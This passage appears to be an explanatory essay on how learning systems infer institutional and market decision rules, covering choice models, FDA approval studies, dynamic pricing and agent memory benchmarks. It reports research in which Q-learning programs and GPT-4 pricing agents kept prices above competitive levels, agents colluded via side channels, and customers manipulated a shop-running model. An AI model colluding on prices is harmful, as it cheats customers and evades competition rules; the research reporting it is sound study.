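*P*(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*V*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The option with the highest score is the most likely choice but not a certain one, which leaves room for everything the analyst didn't measure. To estimate the weights, the analyst tries a set of values, works out the probability that the model gives to each choice the agency actually made, and multiplies these probabilities together. The best weights are those that make the product as large as possible.

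Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimated weights are −0.5 for each million dollars of cost and −0.02 for each home demolished. Route A costs $10 million and demolishes 100 homes, for a score of −7. Route B costs $12 million and demolishes 20 homes, for a score of −6.4. Under the model, the agency has a 65% chance of choosing B. The ratio of the weights, 0.02/0.5, means that the agency acts as though each home were worth $40,000, though that figure may not appear anywhere in its files.

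McFadden used the California decisions to test what form the agency's cost-benefit calculation took, what value it implicitly gave to indirect benefits and costs, and whether political factors influenced it. He claimed only that the organization behaves "as if" it were following the criterion the method finds. Such a criterion is enough to predict the next route, as long as that route resembles the earlier ones.

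The model can make wrong predictions even when its weights are right. Suppose an agency chooses B over A 65% of the time, and then a route almost identical to A is added. The agency would probably still choose B about 65% of the time, and the two versions of A would share the rest. The logit formula instead gives B 48% and each version of A 26%, because it treats the two versions as unrelated options. Economists have since developed models that allow for similar options, but someone has to specify which options are similar.

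In the vessel designer's case, the board either approves or refuses a design, so the same formula applies with two options. Suppose a fit to past verdicts gives a weight of 0.8 to each percentage point of safety margin and −2.4 to the use of a new steel supplier. Three extra points of margin would then offset the new supplier, and the system might start thickening walls to compensate. But the past designs may never have combined a new supplier with a large margin, in which case no board decision supports the trade-off the formula implies. If the members are really objecting to missing test certificates, the extra steel will be wasted.

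### Where the evidence runs out

An agency's choices can fit more than one motive. A highway agency that avoids expensive districts may want to save on compensation, or it may fear residents who can afford lawyers. If house prices and access to lawyers rise together on every route, any weighting of the two motives fits the choices equally well, and a better method of analysis won't show which is right.

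A related difficulty, which researchers call the selective labels problem, is that refused work has no outcome to learn from. Suppose the board considers 100 designs with a new type of weld, refuses 60 and approves 40, and two of the 40 tanks later leak. That is 5% of the approved tanks, but the rate for all 100 designs could be different, because the members may have approved those 40 for something they noticed in the drawings that is missing from the system's data. If none of the refused designs would have leaked, the overall rate is 2%, and if all of them would have, it is 62%. The evidence alone can't narrow that range. Missing data also limits what the system can learn about the board's decision rule. Once it has learned to specify 9-millimetre walls, it gets no more verdicts on thinner ones, so it won't find out if the board starts accepting them.

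Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, measured how much such a gap can matter. Earlier academic studies of FDA review times had mostly included only drugs that the agency eventually approved. When Carpenter and colleagues added the unapproved ones, the estimated effect of firm size on review times more than doubled. Their sample still covered only drugs that firms had submitted, and they thought it quite likely that much of the agency's influence comes earlier, when firms decide whether to apply.

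Reviewers also apply different standards. Suppose one member of the board wants walls of at least 9 millimetres, another wants at least 11, and each reviews half of the vessels. Designs at 10 millimetres will pass half the time. A system that doesn't know who reviewed which vessel will find the board unpredictable and will probably specify 11 millimetres to be safe. If the system can see who signed each decision, it can work out that each reviewer is applying a consistent rule.

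Differences between reviewers can help with selective labels. If vessels are assigned to reviewers at random, and the strict reviewer passes 40 in 100 while the lenient one passes 70, the lenient reviewer will pass some designs that the strict one would have refused, and the system can see how those perform. This works only if the lenient reviewer would pass everything the strict one would, and it fails if the firm sends its awkward jobs to the lenient reviewer.

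Rules change too, sometimes abruptly. In 1992 the United States Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees for reviews, and Olson estimates in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* that this increased review speed by 50%.

Gradual change is harder to notice. UT Austin's *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (2020) reports on a researcher named Polidoro's study of 291 drugs that the FDA approved over 35 years. The more the agency knew about existing drugs for a condition, the longer it took to approve a new one. More than half of the new drugs took over 20 months to approve when there was more information about the older ones, compared with 20% when there was less. An institution's standards can therefore shift because it is learning, without a new law or policy to mark the change.

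A system can reduce the influence of outdated rules by giving recent decisions more weight, but it then has fewer decisions to learn from. If a board makes 12 decisions a year and the system averages over the last five years, 48 of its 60 cases will still reflect the old rule a year after a change. If the system uses only the last year, its 12 cases may be too few to distinguish a new rule from a run of bad luck.

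### Whether experience with an authority pays

These limits apply to people as well, and firms have dealt with regulators for long enough to leave evidence of whether experience helps. The best-known version of the idea that it does comes from a 1974 essay by the legal scholar Marc Galanter on why the "haves" tend to come out ahead in court. He contrasted repeat players, such as insurance companies, with "one-shotters", such as a person injured in a car accident. A repeat player can use earlier cases to prepare for the next one. It knows the officials, it has a reputation to bargain with, and it can accept losing a case now if that helps to produce a better rule later. Galanter was arguing about how courts work and didn't measure these advantages.

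Some of the player's advantages depend on what the player knows about the court, and others on what the court knows about the player. A system that learns from decisions could gain the first kind by itself, but it could gain the second only if the institution came to recognize and trust either the system or the firm named on its submissions.

Studies of the FDA show that experienced firms get faster decisions, but don't clearly separate these two explanations. Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, examined reviews of new drugs between 1990 and 1992 and found that review times varied with the type of firm, even after controlling for the type of drug. According to a summary by Carpenter and colleagues, firms got approval sooner if they did more research, had more employees or had submitted more applications. Olson interpreted this to mean that the agency treats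 such characteristics as signs of quality that it can't observe directly.

Carpenter and colleagues investigated why the FDA approved large firms' drugs faster. Their sample was 766 new drugs that firms submitted between 1979 and 2000, though they lacked company data for some of them. Their statistical model estimated how the time to approval varied with a firm's sales, previous submissions and other characteristics, while allowing for drugs not yet approved. After 15 months, the FDA had approved over 40% of the drugs from the largest firms and 15% of those from small ones.

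Experience explained between 30% and 55% of the large firms' advantage, depending on the model. An increase of one standard deviation, or about six more previous submissions, was associated with a review about three months shorter. Going from one submission to 30 was associated with a review 15 to 18 months shorter, compared with an average review of about 25 months for approved drugs. The effect halved after the 1992 reform.

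Carpenter and colleagues think it was mainly the FDA that learned about the firms. The agency can do lasting damage to its reputation by approving an unsafe drug, so it waits longer when it is unsure of a firm's care and competence, and each submission reduces that uncertainty. As evidence, they note that older firms did not get faster approvals, although they had presumably had longer to learn how the agency works. Previous submissions also mattered more for firms created by mergers. They argue that two large companies that merge have little new to learn about the FDA, whereas the FDA has a new company to assess.

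Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that neither point is conclusive. A firm founded in 1880 may have submitted very few modern drug applications, so its age is a poor measure of what it knows about the agency. Merged firms may also pool their regulatory staff and learn from each other. Carpenter and colleagues suggested checking whether the effect weakens when the FDA loses staff, since departing reviewers would take their knowledge of firms with them. That would be a better test, although firms would also lose the benefit of what they had learned about those reviewers.

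Political influence looks like a weaker explanation. Foreign firms got approvals about two months sooner than American ones, which is hard to reconcile with domestic firms using their connections to speed up approval. Most of the apparent effect of lobbying disappeared once Carpenter and colleagues took previous submissions into account.

Reputation is harder to rule out. *Arbiter of science* (2012) examined 839 applications that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004 and found faster approval for firms with higher scientific status. Status in fields unrelated to the drug had a stronger effect than status in the relevant field. Skill at preparing a heart-drug application can't easily explain why a firm's status in another field would help. However, the sample contained only approved drugs, and Carpenter and colleagues had already shown how much this restriction can distort such estimates.

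The agency's resources also affect review times. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added, slightly more than the reduction associated with six extra submissions. A firm that gained experience while the agency was hiring could easily credit its own skill for faster reviews that every applicant received.

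Research on medical devices gives a better idea of what applicants' knowledge is worth. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Dora Stern, uses more than three decades of approval times for high-risk devices in the United States to compare the first firm to enter a market with later entrants. It found that the first entrants spent 34% longer, or 7.2 months, in the approval process. Earlier studies of drugs had found that going first was an advantage.

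Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device's technology was, although a new kind of device might be expected to take longer because it is harder to assess. Approval times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines. This fits the idea that pioneers lose time partly because nobody has told them what to send, and that followers benefit from knowing. Guidelines could also help the reviewers, who no longer have to work out their own standards as they go, and approval times alone can't separate the two effects.

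If inexperience is a handicap, relaxing the rules should help newcomers most. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared device types for which the FDA had relaxed its requirements with others for which it hadn't. New technologies increased most among smaller firms and those with less regulatory experience. Another version of the paper reports that one type of relaxation increased entry by 72% among firms with no previous device submissions and had no effect on entry by established firms. After a second type, entry by newcomers rose by 600%, but established firms also entered at a much higher rate, so inexperience can't have been the only obstacle. Newcomers tend to lack money as well as knowledge, and lighter requirements reduce the need for both.

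## Learning how a market responds

When a certifier refuses a pressure vessel, a single office has made the decision, and somebody there could explain it. Market feedback combines the choices of many people and reveals little about any one of them. If the manufacturer lets its system price a standard compressed-air tank, the system learns how many tanks sold. Forty sales in March could mean forty customers who would have paid twice as much, or forty who nearly bought elsewhere. If the system orders steel plate, it learns the price and the fill, which is the part of the order that suppliers met.

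The system's own orders also change what it is trying to measure. Suppose suppliers offer 10 tonnes of steel plate at €800 a tonne, 10 more at €820 and 10 more at €850. An order for 5 tonnes costs €800 a tonne. An order for 25 tonnes uses up the two cheaper lots and costs €818 a tonne on average, and the next customer pays €850 until suppliers restock. A system that compared the two invoices might conclude that the price of steel had risen, although the size of its order caused the whole difference. It could avoid this mistake by recording the prices offered just before each order, or by varying order sizes at random so that large orders don't coincide with busy periods.

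The same confusion arises in selling. If the manufacturer charges more in busy months, its records show high prices and high sales together, and a system that fits a line through them will conclude that tanks sell better at higher prices. Competitors make this worse. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, note that pricing software that ignores competitors can underestimate how sensitive customers are to price. When competitors tend to raise their prices at the same time as the manufacturer, few customers leave, and the software attributes this to the product. It will then underestimate how many customers leave when a competitor keeps its price down.

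### What it costs to find a good price

In the simplest version of the problem, a seller with no competitors offers one buyer a price and sees only whether the buyer accepts. Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton analysed this case in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003). The IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits the paper with starting research on learning from posted prices. Kleinberg and Leighton measured regret, the difference in expected revenue between a seller who has to learn and one who knows enough about the buyers to set the best single price in advance. They considered three kinds of buyers. Below, *n* is the number of buyers, and prices run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most anyone would pay.

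If all buyers have the same limit, the seller is looking for a threshold, like the certifier's minimum safety margin. But a refusal loses the whole sale, while a sale at too low a price loses only the difference, so the seller does better to raise the price in small steps than to halve the range. Suppose it knows the limit to within a range of width *w*. It starts at the bottom and raises the price by *w*² for each buyer until one refuses. It makes at most 1/*w* increases and loses at most *w* on each sale, so the sales cost it at most 1 in total, and the refusal costs at most 1 more. The range has now shrunk from *w* to *w*². Starting from 1/2, the width shrinks to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536 in successive rounds. Five rounds are enough for a million buyers and six for a trillion, so the regret grows only as log log *n* for *n* buyers.

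Buyers who differ at random are much harder to learn about. *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* assumes that each buyer's limit is an independent draw from one unknown distribution. According to the summary of results in *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018), no method can make regret grow more slowly than √*n*, and under some assumptions about demand a seller can achieve √(*n* log *n*). For a million buyers, these bounds are about 1,000 and 3,700 full-price sales, ignoring constant factors.

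Chance explains most of the difference. Suppose 40% of customers would buy a fitting at €50 and 35% would buy it at €60. The higher price then earns €21 per customer instead of €20. To detect that €1 difference reliably (at two standard errors), the seller needs about 5,700 customers at each price. If every customer had the same maximum price, one customer at each price would be enough to show which price earns more.

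In the worst case, an opponent chooses the buyers' limits to hurt the seller, without seeing the seller's random choices. Regret then grows roughly as *n*^(2/3), or 10,000 full-price sales for a million buyers. This rate comes from a trade-off over how many prices to try. If the seller tries *K* evenly spaced prices, the best of them may be 1/*K* below the ideal, which loses up to *n*/*K* in total. The seller also loses about √(*Kn*) in finding the best of the *K* prices. The two losses are equal when *K* is the cube root of *n*. For a million buyers, that means 100 prices and a loss of 10,000 from each source.

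These rates measure lost revenue rather than how well the seller knows demand. A seller that has found a good price has no reason to find out how many people would buy at half that price, so it may earn nearly the maximum and still know only a small part of the demand curve. Chhabra and Das, in *Learning the Demand Curve in Posted-Price Digital Goods Auctions*, also found that standard methods with good regret guarantees can be slow to converge. Besbes and Zeevi (2008), in *Dynamic Pricing Without Knowing the Demand Function*, study a further problem for real sellers. When a seller has a fixed stock and a deadline, each item sold while testing a low price leaves one fewer to sell later.

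A distributor who buys a tank every month might refuse a price it would gladly pay, to bring down the next one. The seller's record of refusals then partly reflects what the distributor wants the seller to believe. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed analyse this situation in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

When a firm has a competitor, its best price depends on what the competitor will do next. Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs could learn to set prices under these conditions by trial and error. Two programs, each acting as a firm, repeatedly set the price of their own product in a simulated market. Each product cost 1 to make. If both firms charged the competitive price of about 1.47, neither could gain in a single period by being the only one to change its price. A monopolist who owned both firms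 would have charged about 1.92.

The programs used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated values. Each program could choose among 15 prices, and it saw the two prices from the previous period, which gave 225 possible situations and 3,375 table entries. After every period it also saw its own profit, and it updated one entry:

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best value in the next situation)

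Here *α* sets how fast the program learns and *δ* sets how much weight it gives to future profit. In the main experiment *α* was 0.15 and *δ* was 0.95. If an entry was 5.8, the profit was 0.3 and the highest entry for the next situation was 6.0, the new value would be 0.85 × 5.8 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6.0), or 5.83. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value.

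The programs' prices nearly always ended up above the competitive price but rarely as high as the monopoly price. When both programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In the main experiment, their profits averaged 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Across different learning settings, this figure ranged from 70% to 90%. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

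Calvano and colleagues point out that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that had failed to learn might also overcharge. So the researchers waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price. When its price had settled at 1.78, for example, it cut it by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the first program's cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. After accounting for the response, the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it typically cost the program that made it 3–4% of its long-run profit.

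They also removed the conditions that punishment needs. Programs with no memory of past prices earned little more than the competitive profit. When *δ* was 0.35, so that future profit hardly mattered, the gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the coarse price grid. These results make it unlikely that prices were high simply because the programs failed to learn.

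An obvious objection is that the programs learned slowly. At a typical setting, they took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Prices started to rise much earlier, and developers could train programs in simulation first, but the learning transferred poorly. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered, though not completely, in under a tenth of the original time.

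### Language models in the same market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 in almost the same market and found high prices within 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or how the market worked.

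Small changes in the instructions affected prices considerably. When the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods. Prices were even higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, when the agent was instructed not to undermine profitability, and profits came close to the monopoly maximum.

The agents' notes suggest part of the reason. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. Prices rose by 0.039 on average when the sentence was about avoiding a price war and fell by 0.038 when it was about undercutting. The notes therefore influence prices, but these effects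 are small compared with the gap of at least 0.2 between the agents' prices and the competitive price. Some of the change may also have come from losing the agent's other notes, which the replacement erased.

The evidence that these agents punish undercutting is weaker than it was for Calvano's programs. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, a competitor's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of about 0.01 by the agent in the next period, compared with about 0.002 under the other instructions. The agents clearly charged high prices, but by the standard that Calvano and colleagues set, the evidence that they colluded is less clear. High prices might also be hard to sustain if firms could choose their agents' instructions. When an agent with the higher-price instructions competed with one that had the undercutting reminder, both charged more than the competitive price,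 but the agent with the reminder earned more.

Prices were also high when Fish and colleagues repeated the higher-price condition with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, averaging 1.79 over 21 runs, with a median of 1.72. Their related work found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied a different market, where agents chose how much of several goods to supply, and found that they divided the market between them. All these markets are much simpler than real ones, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge of theirs.

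### What the models already knew

A language model already knows a lot of economics when it enters such a market. Fish and colleagues asked new agents, before they had received any feedback, whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, and the agents answered yes all 20 times. The researchers also think it plausible that models learn collusive pricing from published research and antitrust cases. Their paper first circulated in January 2024, so a model released in December 2025 may have been trained on it.

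But agents can't have learned the right price in training, because Fish and colleagues multiplied all the money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10. An agent had to find the right level from its results. In a test without competitors, GPT-4 came close to the best price within 100 periods in all three runs, one at each scale. It could narrow its search because it knew its unit cost and the instructions discouraged prices above a stated ceiling, but nobody had told it how much customers would pay.

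The agents' notes helped with this search. All 12 runs with notes settled on the best price, but only 6 did when the experimenters erased the notes after every period. Both groups still saw the last 100 periods of results, so the comparison measures how much an agent's own conclusions add to the raw record. The agents learned the particular numbers from experience, while general ideas, such as that lower prices sell more, were in the model from the start.

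### Agents that run shops

An agent running a shop must set prices, find suppliers, choose stock and deal with customers. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) gives a language model a simulated vending machine to run. Each task is easy, but performance often deteriorated over long runs, so more experience of the market didn't reliably make the agents better at serving it.

Later editions of Vending-Bench are more demanding. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending benchmark, reports that Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and that in its Arena version several agents compete, each with one machine. In 2026 Andon Labs, which produces Vending-Bench, reported an experiment in which agents could communicate by means other than their prices. According to Fish and colleagues, the models used these means to collude.

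These benchmarks are not very informative about learning, because they mainly score how much money the business makes. As *AutoVend* points out, the final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. One agent may finish richer because it discovered which supplier overcharges, and another because it haggled well from the first day. Erasing an agent's notes, as Fish and colleagues did, would help to separate these cases. (General benchmarks of learning from experience make comparisons of this sort.)

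In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, ran a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius started with most of the concepts it needed. According to its system prompt, which Willison reproduces in part in *Project Vend*, it owned a vending machine, should buy popular products from wholesalers and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It also had a web search tool and somewhere to keep notes.

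Anthropic credited Claudius with finding suppliers of unusual items, but Claudius found them by searching the web, not by learning from dealings with them. The company concluded that Claudius made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

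In the second phase, the shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also used newer models, gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers and kept changing the set-up, so the improvement can't simply be credited to accumulated experience. The customer records may have helped Claudius learn, but the profit figures don't separate their effect from that of a better model. The Decoder reports that manipulation by customers remained a significant problem.

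### A system with no concept of a market

Calvano's programs are the closest evidence on domain-restricted systems, because they had no concept of a customer, a competitor or a price war. They still learned to respond to a competitor, so withholding economics from a system won't by itself stop it from learning this.

The programs did get some help from their designers. The table's starting values came from the true profit formula, averaged over a competitor's random prices, and the range of prices ran from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. Neither seems to have been essential. When Calvano and colleagues started every entry at the same high value, the programs colluded almost perfectly. When they extended the range down to just below cost, the profit gain stayed above 60%. It mattered more that the programs saw their competitor's prices. A pressure-vessel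 designer that saw only its own invoices could not have learned to punish a competitor's price cut, because it would have had no record of the cut.

If the manufacturer changed its tank prices once a week, 850,000 periods would take more than 16,000 years. That figure overstates the difficulty of learning how a market responds, because Q-learning treats every combination of prices as unrelated to the others. Calvano and colleagues note that methods which treat similar prices alike may learn faster. An engineering system can already fit a smooth curve to a few noisy measurements of the strength of steel, and it could do the same with sales just as easily.

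Such a system could probably learn within a few dozen orders that large orders cost more per tonne, if it varied their size. Finding the most profitable tank price could take thousands of customers. Learning how a particular competitor reacts would take even longer, unless the market moves very fast, and most of that knowledge would be useless against a different competitor.

GPT-4 reached high prices in a few hundred periods, but its knowledge of economics doesn't fully explain the difference in speed, because it is also a much more capable learner than a table of 3,375 numbers. A fairer test, which nobody appears to have run, would give the same market to an equally capable model trained on engineering and no economics.

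## Written memory: turning outcomes into rules

The notes that helped GPT-4 find the best price in a simulated market were a simple form of written memory. Many language-model agents now learn this way, partly because retraining a model after every batch of results is expensive. After a task, the model writes down a lesson, and when a similar task comes up, software adds the lesson to the model's input.

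When a system learns from an institution's decision, the lesson it draws is a guess at part of the institution's decision rule. The system can lose or invent information at each of the several steps between that decision and its next submission.

### From a refusal to the next design

Suppose the pressure-vessel designer submits a compressed-air tank with an 8-millimetre wall, and the review board returns it with the note "Wall too thin for a tank mounted on a truck". The system first has to record the design, the verdict, the date and the note, but it won't have the phone call in which the chairman told the sales manager about a tank that cracked last winter. It may also fail to recognize a correction. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) gives the example of a user who remarks, "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts". The user probably wants this done in every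 later report, but the remark reads like an aside.

Next, a model extracts a lesson. A faithful one would be "an 8-millimetre wall was too thin for a truck-mounted tank". The model might instead write "the board refuses walls under 9 millimetres", which omits the truck and adds a number that nobody mentioned. It might also add a motive, such as a worry about vibration. That would be a sensible guess, but in the notes it would look the same as something the board wrote.

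The system then stores the lesson under some label. If the label is "compressed-air tanks", a search may not find the lesson when the next truck-mounted tank holds nitrogen. The system can also lose track of how much evidence supports a lesson. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, object to ranking notes by success rate alone, because that ignores the difference in evidence between a note that worked in its only attempt and one that worked in 97 of 100. A simple correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each note's record. The first note then scores 2/3, or 0.67, and the second scores 98/102, or 0.96.

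If the notes already include "8-millimetre walls pass", the system has to reconcile the two, either by replacing the old note or by working out that each holds for a different kind of tank. Merging notes can produce a rule that no reviewer applies. If one reviewer wants at least 9 millimetres and another wants at least 11, a merged note of 10 millimetres matches neither. To avoid this, Vahdat and Vaezipoor's software records who made each correction. When two users want different revenue measures, it stores both rules and applies the one preferred by the user who is asking.

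Retrieval usually means searching for notes that are similar in meaning to the current task. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that such searches miss rules about format. A rule that every drawing must carry the certifier's job number applies to a request for a steam drum, but its wording has little to do with steam drums. A search at the start of a job can also come too early, because the system may not learn that a tank is going on a truck until it is halfway through the specification.

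Finally, the model has to act on the lesson. It may ignore the lesson or apply it where it doesn't fit, such as to a tank that will be bolted to a concrete floor. The result becomes a new record, and the system has to decide which notes helped or hurt. If the model had five notes when it produced an approved design, the approval doesn't show which of them helped. Xu and colleagues handle this by repeating the task with each note left out in turn. That is possible with a coding exercise, but a board won't review the same tank five more times.

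### When the written policy is incomplete

An agent that deals with an institution may start with the institution's published rules in its memory. If those rules are wrong or incomplete, an agent that follows them exactly will keep making the same mistake. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon et al., 2026) tested whether an agent could learn where a written policy differs from what the organization actually requires.

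Choi and colleagues define a policy gap as any situation and action where the written policy permits the action and the required policy forbids it, or the reverse. They call it an execution failure when an agent fails to follow the written policy, and an alignment failure when it follows the written policy faithfully and still does the wrong thing. Practice at following the policy helps only with execution failures.

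Their test extends τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a retailer under a written policy. Auditors had found tasks where the benchmark's answer key contradicted its own policy document. The usual remedy would be to correct the key. Choi and colleagues kept the key, treated it as the true requirement, and treated the document as the organization's imperfect attempt to write that requirement down. They found three kinds of gap:

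- Ambiguous scope. The airline's policy gives insured customers a full refund if they cancel for "health or weather reasons", and agents take this list as complete. The answer key accepts other reasons, such as a work conflict.
- Missing exceptions. The retailer's policy allows a customer to exchange an item only for a different version of the same product. The key also allows an identical replacement when the item arrived broken.
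- False dependencies. The airline's policy offers compensation to eligible customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their booking. The key awards it whether or not they want to change anything.

Choi and colleagues wrote three "sister tasks" for each of the ten tasks that these gaps affected. One was simpler than the original, one involved a different customer or product, and one added distractions. An agent that had only memorized the original answer would probably fail when the customer changed. The sister tasks came straight after their originals, so the test measured whether an agent could apply a correction immediately, not months later.

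PolicyBank, a proposed memory system, organizes its entries by action, such as cancelling an insured booking. Each entry covers when the action comes up, what to check first, who is eligible and what to do. A "key insight" field records how the written policy differs from the real requirement. The agent looks up entries during the conversation. After each task, a separate model reads the transcript and a developer's feedback, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves the memory unchanged.

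The researchers compared PolicyBank with three earlier systems. Synapse retrieves transcripts of past successes, Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) turns successes into step-by-step plans, and ReasoningBank draws lessons from both successes and failures. Agents completed the following shares of the sister tasks on a single attempt:

| Memory | Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | Retail, Gemini 3 Pro | Retail, Claude Opus 4.5 |
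|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 30% | 31% | 47% |
| Synapse | 2% | 33% | 36% | 27% |
| AWM | 1% | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| ReasoningBank | 23% | 45% | 64% | 45% |
| PolicyBank | 74% | 72% | 83% | 78% |

Among the earlier memory systems, only Synapse and AWM had near-zero success, and only with Gemini on the airline tasks, although Choi and colleagues describe the earlier systems in general that way. Both systems keep only successes, so they discard the failures that would have exposed a gap. ReasoningBank did much better in most cases. With Claude on the retail tasks, though, none of the three earlier systems beat having no memory.

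PolicyBank's best result, closing 82% of the gap between no memory and a "human oracle", also comes from the airline tasks with Gemini. The oracle is the researchers' own corrected wording of the policy. The agent succeeded 1% of the time with no memory, 74% with PolicyBank and 90% with the oracle.

The instructions to the model that updates the memory probably helped. They explain that failures can come from gaps in the written policy and describe common patterns. One example is a policy that allows cancellation only for specific reasons when insurance is meant to give customers more freedom. The test contains almost exactly this gap, and nine of the 21 airline sister tasks concern it.

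The feedback was also more helpful than most institutions would give. A cooperative developer marked each task as passed or failed and explained what the agent should have done. Without the explanations, Gemini's success rate on the airline sister tasks fell from 74% to 31%, and its chance of succeeding at the same task four times in a row fell from 48% to zero. A failing mark alone doesn't show which clause of the policy caused the failure.

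A success rate of 31% is still far above 1%, so the agent did learn something from verdicts alone. But the model that interpreted those verdicts also had the written policy, the full transcript and a description of common gaps. A system that had only a refused design and no copy of the board's rules would have much less information to learn from.

Corrections can also go too far. After the agent wrongly refused one cancellation, the updating model broadened the insurance rule. This fixed the sister tasks, but the agent then allowed a cancellation it should have refused, so the updating model had to narrow the rule to unforeseen reasons. The researchers' own statements of the requirement also differ, with one covering unforeseen circumstances and another covering any reason the customer gives. If people who have the answer key can't quite settle the wording, a system that infers it from refusals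 will probably need several attempts.

### Lessons that nobody states

An agent can learn from a developer's explanation or from evidence without comment, such as the nine days that large steel orders take to clear. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's benchmark, DC-Bench, tests both in 71 scenarios where an agent works as a financial analyst or in customer support. The agent's earlier work and any corrections concern one company, and the test request concerns another. A GPT-4 judge and some automatic checks measure how well the agent follows the earlier lesson.

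In ten of the scenarios, the agent can learn the lesson only from its own record of using software tools, such as a call that failed and then worked after the agent changed it, or a step that repeatedly went wrong. Without memory, the agent scored 0% on these scenarios. Two systems that analysed the record for such patterns scored 78% and 90%. The other memory systems, including two that turn past work into reusable procedures, scored between 0% and 20%.

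Even with the whole earlier conversation in its context, the agent scored 0% on these unstated lessons. When Vahdat and Vaezipoor added the extracted rules, it scored over 80%. To extract the rules, a separate model read the tool calls and their results and wrote an instruction for each recurring problem. The researchers hid the rest of the conversation from this model because it wrote rules about everything when it could see the full conversation.

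By analogy, the vessel designer could have a complete log of order sizes and clearance dates and still not detect the purchasing office's €10,000 limit, unless some part of the system looks for such patterns. DC-Bench doesn't test this directly. A failed tool call usually produces an immediate error, whereas a nine-day wait produces no message and could have several causes. The extracting models in DC-Bench and PolicyBank were also general-purpose, and there seems to be no similar test of a domain-restricted system.

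Agents often ignored corrections retrieved in the user's original words, but followed them more consistently when a model had rewritten them as instructions. Adding a one-sentence reason to each instruction didn't help and sometimes slightly lowered compliance. Vahdat and Vaezipoor suggest that a model given a reason may evaluate the instruction and override it. Their full system, which rewrites lessons as instructions and delivers them at the step where they apply, reached 95% compliance across all scenarios, compared with 55% for a simple search of past records and 10% for no memory.

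They also found that memory can make an agent fail at work it already does correctly. In a scenario that tests whether the agent avoids applying a rule to a case it doesn't fit, the agent scored 100% with no memory and 0% with three of the team's five systems. The team built the benchmark, the five systems and the adapted versions of two competing methods, so the margins between them may be larger than they would be in an outside test. The final system also combined several changes, and the results don't show how much each one contributed.

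### Review comments that become standing rules

In software development, the nearest equivalent to a review board is code review, in which other engineers check each change. Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe coding agents that learn from code review on a working platform with more than 35 services. An engineer who accepts a reviewer's comment on an agent's code then judges whether the same mistake could plausibly happen elsewhere. If so, the comment becomes a rule in a text file that every agent reads at the start of each session. The agents also go through a checklist based on the rules before they submit anything.

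Over four weeks and 11 recorded sessions, the file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18, and all but two of the new rules appeared in the first two weeks. Only seven of the 18 came from human reviewers, though the paper describes the rules as coming from review feedback. Four came from automated review tools, three from failures in live software, and four from the agents' own analysis.

None of the nine mistakes that Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked happened again in 74 "session-exposures". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they counted every session that came after each mistake's rule, including incident investigations and maintenance sessions in which the agent may have had no chance to make the mistake. Even if all 74 had been independent opportunities, the absence of repeats would rule out only recurrence rates above about 4%, at 95% confidence. They acknowledge that they had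 no comparison group, so it is unclear how often the mistakes would have recurred without the rules.

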